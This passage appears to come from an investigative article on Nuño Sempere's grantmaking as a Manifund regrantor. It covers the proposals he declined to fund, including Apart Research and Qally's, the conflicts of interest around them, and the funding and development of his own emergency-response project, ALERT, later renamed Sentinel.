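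But it is unclear whether RCG or anyone else ever got the $5,000. Regenfuss's transaction list shows $1,000 going to Freeman's Manifund profile and $5,000 leaving as a bank withdrawal, but not where the $5,000 went next. If it then sat unspent in Sempere's budget, the refund did no more good than leaving the money with Regenfuss would have.

Regenfuss also gave the clearest account of his grant, although he had the least to show for it. He named competitors, explained his decision and kept answering Manifund's automatic requests for updates, which continued every six months because he hadn't marked the project as closed. Van Diemen posted no final report on the project page. Rivadeneira's final report was two sentences long and didn't say how many hours he had worked or how far he had got. Sempere would have needed that information to price the next such project better.

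## Proposals he did not fund, and the project he ran himself

Sempere was sometimes more demanding with proposals he was unlikely to fund than with those he funded. He asked Regenfuss one question before giving him $5,000 for the lamp company, but he asked four questions about a $3,600 biosecurity proposal.

### Nathan Young: too close to fund

Nathan Young is a forecaster who builds tools for thinking in groups, including Estimaker, for making quantified models, and Viewpoints, for finding where people disagree. A Manifund list of forecasting projects includes his request for a five-person development team, in which he asks whether decisions would improve if experts wrote down probabilities more often. This is probably the proposal Sempere commented on.

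Sempere wrote on Manifund that he had "too many conflicts of interest to fund this myself", without saying what they were. He then argued for the work at length. He thought that the people who best understand a problem often can't convince anyone else, or that a small group settles the question and hands its opinion down. He felt that his former employer, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, had paid too much attention to the technical side of estimation and too little to this social side. He was also strongly averse to doing such work himself, because it took patience he lacked.

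He sketched how Young's tools might fit together. A survey would first show where a community disagreed, and someone from each camp would build a model of their view. After the public had heard the models explained, the camps would work on a joint one, leaving the points they couldn't settle as inputs for readers to fill in. Young had already got several podcast guests to build models about AI in Estimaker.

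Sempere was still not neutral after stepping aside, because other regrantors could read his praise and had no way to judge how much his ties to Young mattered. The praise doesn't seem to have helped Young much. Young's Manifund transactions show small gifts to other people's projects but no money for his own.

Conflicts like this may partly explain why so little of Sempere's money went to forecasting. He knew that field best, so he was more likely to know the applicants personally.

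### The cost of airborne disease: who would use the number?

Joel Becker, the regrantor who had doubts about RCG, also ran Qally's, a nonprofit that estimates cost-effectiveness. In *Boosting advocacy for investment in and deployment of technologies*, Qally's asked for at least $3,600, or 60 hours of work, to help finish an estimate of what airborne diseases cost the United States each year. Vivian Belenky and Richard Bruns had already done much of it, and the main gap was long COVID. They hoped to use one large number to persuade policymakers to pay for cleaner indoor air, which would also protect people in a worse pandemic.

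Sempere said he didn't understand the biosecurity world and was probably "a bad funder here". He still asked whether any decision-makers would act differently because of the estimate, what it would be worth without long COVID, who would do the work, and why Becker was raising money $3,600 at a time.

Becker had answers to three of these. Belenky thought the estimate would probably never be published without the long COVID figure. He and a colleague, Aron Lajko, would do that part. The sum was small, he explained, because two funds had turned down his request for general support earlier in the year, rightly, he thought, and he had only begun looking seriously for projects after US officials approved his work visa petition about four weeks before.

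He was still waiting for emails about the decision-makers. This mattered most, because an estimate improves air quality only if someone acts on it. Belenky later told another funder, who posts as arenal, about a couple of customers who wanted the estimate soon, and arenal offered a grant. But arenal had also heard conflicting opinions about whether policymakers pay attention to analyses they didn't commission. Becker agreed the scepticism was fair and added that critics could more easily undermine a quick estimate.

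Austin Chen had already covered the project's minimum funding. He trusted Becker and Belenky and thought Manifund might one day hire Qally's, though his uninformed guess was that long COVID was "not a big problem". The project received $8,000 in 2023, enough for about 133 hours of work, and another $200 later. The payments are listed without donors' names, but Sempere never posted a rationale for a gift. Nobody posted a final report, so Sempere's question about who would use the number still has no public answer.

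### Apart Research: would they have succeeded anyway?

Apart Research runs weekend events where people try out AI safety research, then helps the most promising participants turn their projects into papers. Some remarks on Sempere's profile are almost certainly about Apart's 2023 proposal. He thought it looked "shiny" and considered giving a small amount, because the organisation's accomplishments seemed valuable and the application seemed thoughtful.

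He also wondered why nobody else had funded the proposal yet, whether the application was exaggerated, and whether it might be more efficient to fund the researchers directly. His biggest doubt was about counterfactual impact. If someone attended a hackathon and later got a research post at Oxford, he could not be sure that they wouldn't have found something equally impressive without Apart.

Apart replied on Manifund that submitted or accepted papers are often critical to the careers of the people it supports, and that these people are less likely to turn a hackathon project into a paper without its help. Fellows supported the first claim by reporting that they had spent most of their job interviews discussing their Apart research. Apart admitted that evidence for the second was harder to find and relied on the fellows' belief that they couldn't have done it alone.

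That is weak evidence, because people who have just received help cannot easily judge what they would have done without it. Sempere would have learned more by comparing applicants whom Apart narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. He added that with so much money at stake, someone should evaluate the proposal in depth "rather than casually". Apart could be one of his three unidentified recipients, because he had held some money back for it, but he posted no rationale for a grant.

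In its spring 2025 appeal, Apart Research reported raising about $680,000 over the previous year from other funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It counted 22 peer-reviewed publications and more than 3,500 participants in its events. On Sempere's main question, it offered an anecdote about an entrepreneur who joined METR, which evaluates AI models, "largely because of our event".

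Its funding was due to run out that June. It wanted $954,800 for a full year and needed $238,700 to keep its research and events going for three months. With $120,000 it could survive, but would have to cut staff and all its programmes. According to Manifund, the appeal raised about $135,000, including $100,000 from Richard Ngo, $10,000 from Ryan Kidd, $5,000 from Gavin Leech and $50 from Sempere, all of them regrantors.

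Ngo and Leech are the two larger donors whose reasons are public. Ngo valued a culture of hands-on experimentation and thought Apart had built one well. Leech liked Apart's results, its leaders' technical knowledge and its openness. Neither donor settled the counterfactual question. During the appeal, Apart Research said that its cofounder Esben Kran had become chairman and was serving as interim chief executive while the board looked for a replacement. Kran was also building Seldon, a for-profit sister organisation, and Apart was reorganising its programmes.

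### ALERT: asking his fellow regrantors for money

In December 2023 Sempere asked for funding for his own project, ALERT, which later became Sentinel. Neither resulted from the grants he made to others.

The idea came from *Case for emergency response teams* (technicalities and Kulveit, 2022), a forum post written with Gavin Leech. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some of those involved had run Epidemic Forecasting, a research group that advised legislators and international bodies. They thought it would have done much better if its members had trained together beforehand. Paying good people to wait for a disaster would be wasteful, so they proposed a reserve of 30 to 50 specialists and managers who would keep their normal jobs. Each would be more than 90% likely to be available at two days' notice. A small permanent organisation would watch for emergencies and bring the reservists together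 once a year for a one- or two-week exercise.

By October 2022 the first ALERT had seed funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists, and was close to hiring a director, but it then faded. In his proposal, *ALERT := Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team*, Sempere blamed "the vicissitudes of life" and said the project lacked execution, not theory. Earlier attempts had also tried to win over large funders, who were slow to trust anyone. He wanted to start with whatever worked: reservists who could drop their jobs, forecasters with some basic way to raise an alarm, and a practice emergency. He hoped a few people would each contribute $20,000 to $50,000.

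Sempere liked that ALERT didn't require him to predict what a catastrophe would look like, and called it "a bet on variance". Many AI safety projects help only if their assumptions about the danger are roughly right, whereas a general reserve becomes more valuable the more surprising the future is. But a general team may not know enough about the emergency it faces, which is presumably why the 2022 plan called for expertise in fields from medicine to nuclear weapons.

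The project raised $18,466 on Manifund, and nearly all of it is traceable:

| Donor | Amount | Where the money came from |
|---|---|---|
| Joel Becker | $8,000, in three payments | His regranting budget |
| Isaak Freeman | $5,000 | His regranting budget |
| Gavin Leech | $5,000 | Not shown |
| Isabel Juniewicz | $50 | Not shown |
| Everyone else | $416 | Not shown |

Joel Becker's budget is the clearest case. His Manifund page lists a $50,000 deposit and $2,500 in gifts, and his outgoing donations from that round add up to exactly $52,500. The $8,000 that Qally's had received left his account separately, as a withdrawal, so the matching figure is a coincidence. Isaak Freeman's page balances in the same way, with the $8,101 he hadn't spent going back to Manifund. Gavin Leech's page lists him as a regrantor in 2025 but doesn't show what he was spending in 2023. Juniewicz was a researcher at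 Open Philanthropy.

At least $13,000, or 70% of the total, therefore came from other regrantors' budgets. At most $416 could have come from Sempere's regranting budget, and there is no evidence that any did. He had promised to contribute some of his consulting income, so any money he gave might have come from that instead.

Manifund would have allowed him to use his budget on his own project. It stated on its website in 2025 that regrantors could donate to their own projects and that it would examine these more closely before paying out. The rule was probably similar in 2023, when Becker wrote on the Qally's page that he was "apparently allowed to fund myself" but didn't want to. The rule doesn't mention regrantors funding one another.

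Becker handled his conflicts of interest differently from how Sempere had handled his with Young. He wrote that Sempere was his friend and that his own biosecurity project, Dendritic, might one day work with ALERT, but he still donated. Freeman said only that he was matching Becker's reasoning and donation, though half of the key introductions for the first attempt at ALERT had come from an event Freeman organised. Leech had also worked on that attempt and called it his most important project of the previous year.

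These donors knew the idea well, but their support is weaker evidence of ALERT's quality than the same money from strangers would be. Sempere later described early funding from peers he respected as "a hard to fake signal of promisingness". This is partly true, because Becker was running short of money and wanted to fund other projects before the end of the year. But Becker admitted that he hadn't thought about whether Sempere was the right leader. He believed that Open Philanthropy had held back from similar projects because it wanted an exceptional one. Leech, who knew Sempere's work better, said he had the qualities of honesty, clarity and a hunger for information "while lacking some others".

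Becker's other worry was that ALERT would raise an alarm and nobody would respond. Dendritic planned to handle monitoring, alarms and response together, as computer security centres do.

### Sentinel

By mid-2024 ALERT had become Sentinel, with a website, a fiscal sponsor and more funding. Sempere and three other forecasters looked for events that might grow into catastrophes and published weekly minutes of what they found. Software based on language models helped them sift about two million news items a week. A separate response team would act when the forecasters raised an alarm.

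The response team had a trial run during Iran's attacks on Israel, presumably those of April 2024. Sempere didn't publish what the team did or how well the trial went. In the same Manifund update, he said he felt much better about Sentinel's ability to detect a Chinese invasion of Taiwan days or weeks ahead than about its ability "to do anything about it". Both teams were now in one organisation, as Becker had wanted, but there was still the gap he feared between detecting a threat and responding to it.

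That summer Sentinel followed the spread of mpox, then widely known as monkeypox. In its fundraising appeal, Sentinel said it had correctly predicted that the World Health Organization would declare an international public health emergency, which happened in August 2024. The appeal doesn't give the forecast's probability or date. A 90% forecast made a month ahead would be much more impressive than a 55% forecast made the day before, though it would still be only one correct forecast.

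Rai Sur, a software engineer who had worked on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, joined as cofounder in 2024. Sempere said Sur complemented his skills and was "working out great". The two wanted to go full time, and their *Sentinel funding memo* (Sempere and Sur, 2024) set out annual budgets from $345,800 to $851,500. The smallest included $130,000 for their salaries and $50,000 each for forecasting and response, and would have paid for five forecasters and 20 reservists.

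Some early readers had told Sempere and Sur to do only the forecasting and leave the response to others. The two conceded that the response team was unproven, but argued that working alongside forecasters would let it start sooner, perhaps by days, and recruit people for whichever risks were growing. Where a capable organisation already existed, the team would try to get it to act faster. Otherwise the team would do the work itself until someone better took over.

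Their main example was VaccinateCA, a volunteer group that phoned pharmacies during the COVID-19 pandemic to ask which had vaccine, and published better information than the government did. It is good evidence that outsiders can respond well. But everyone already knew about the pandemic by then, so the example doesn't show that an early warning from forecasters would have helped. The benefit of early warning is the main reason to pair the two teams.

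Several people who praised or supported Sentinel on its fundraising page had reservations about the response team:

- Jaime Sevilla, RCG's cofounder, was "more cautious about the rapid response angle" but willing to bet on Sempere. The minutes had become his main source of news outside AI.
- JS Denain, a donor, called the team a higher-variance bet, though a sensible one, because people around him did too much analysis and took too little action.
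- Saul Munn thought Sentinel was among the best uses of extra money for forecasting. He was less sure that it could prevent or soften a catastrophe it had predicted.
- A commenter called ampdot asked what procedures the team had for reacting quickly. Sur replied that it had no operational documents yet, only the minutes and a Slack workspace for alerts and coordination.

Another donor, Robert Cousineau, didn't share these doubts and gave mainly because of the response team. Denain also had a reservation about the forecasts. He read the minutes every week and learned interesting things, but they hadn't yet changed any of his decisions, though he expected they would if bird flu became dangerous. Sempere had asked Qally's much the same question about how its disease estimate would affect decisions. Sentinel's answer at that point was mostly that well-informed people liked reading the minutes.

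Sevilla and RCG's other founder, Juan B. García Martínez, both endorsed the appeal after Sempere had supported their group. They weren't independent judges of his work, though nothing suggests they had an arrangement with him.

The fundraiser brought in $42,384, according to Longterm Wiki's *Fund Sentinel for Q1-2025*, an entry in a machine-compiled database. That was about 12% of the smallest annual budget. Sentinel's other funding included $85,000 from a private donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund in July 2024, and a $50,000 grant in 2025 from Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, which also funds projects.

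Sempere wrote in 2024 that he might prefer a small project that could last indefinitely to a larger one that "lives or dies" by one funder's decision. Sentinel has survived as roughly the first kind. Small donations were still arriving around the start of 2026, and late that year Sempere's Manifund profile described him as Sentinel's cofounder and head of foresight. He has posted nothing on Manifund since 2024 that shows whether the response team is now as developed as the forecasting team.
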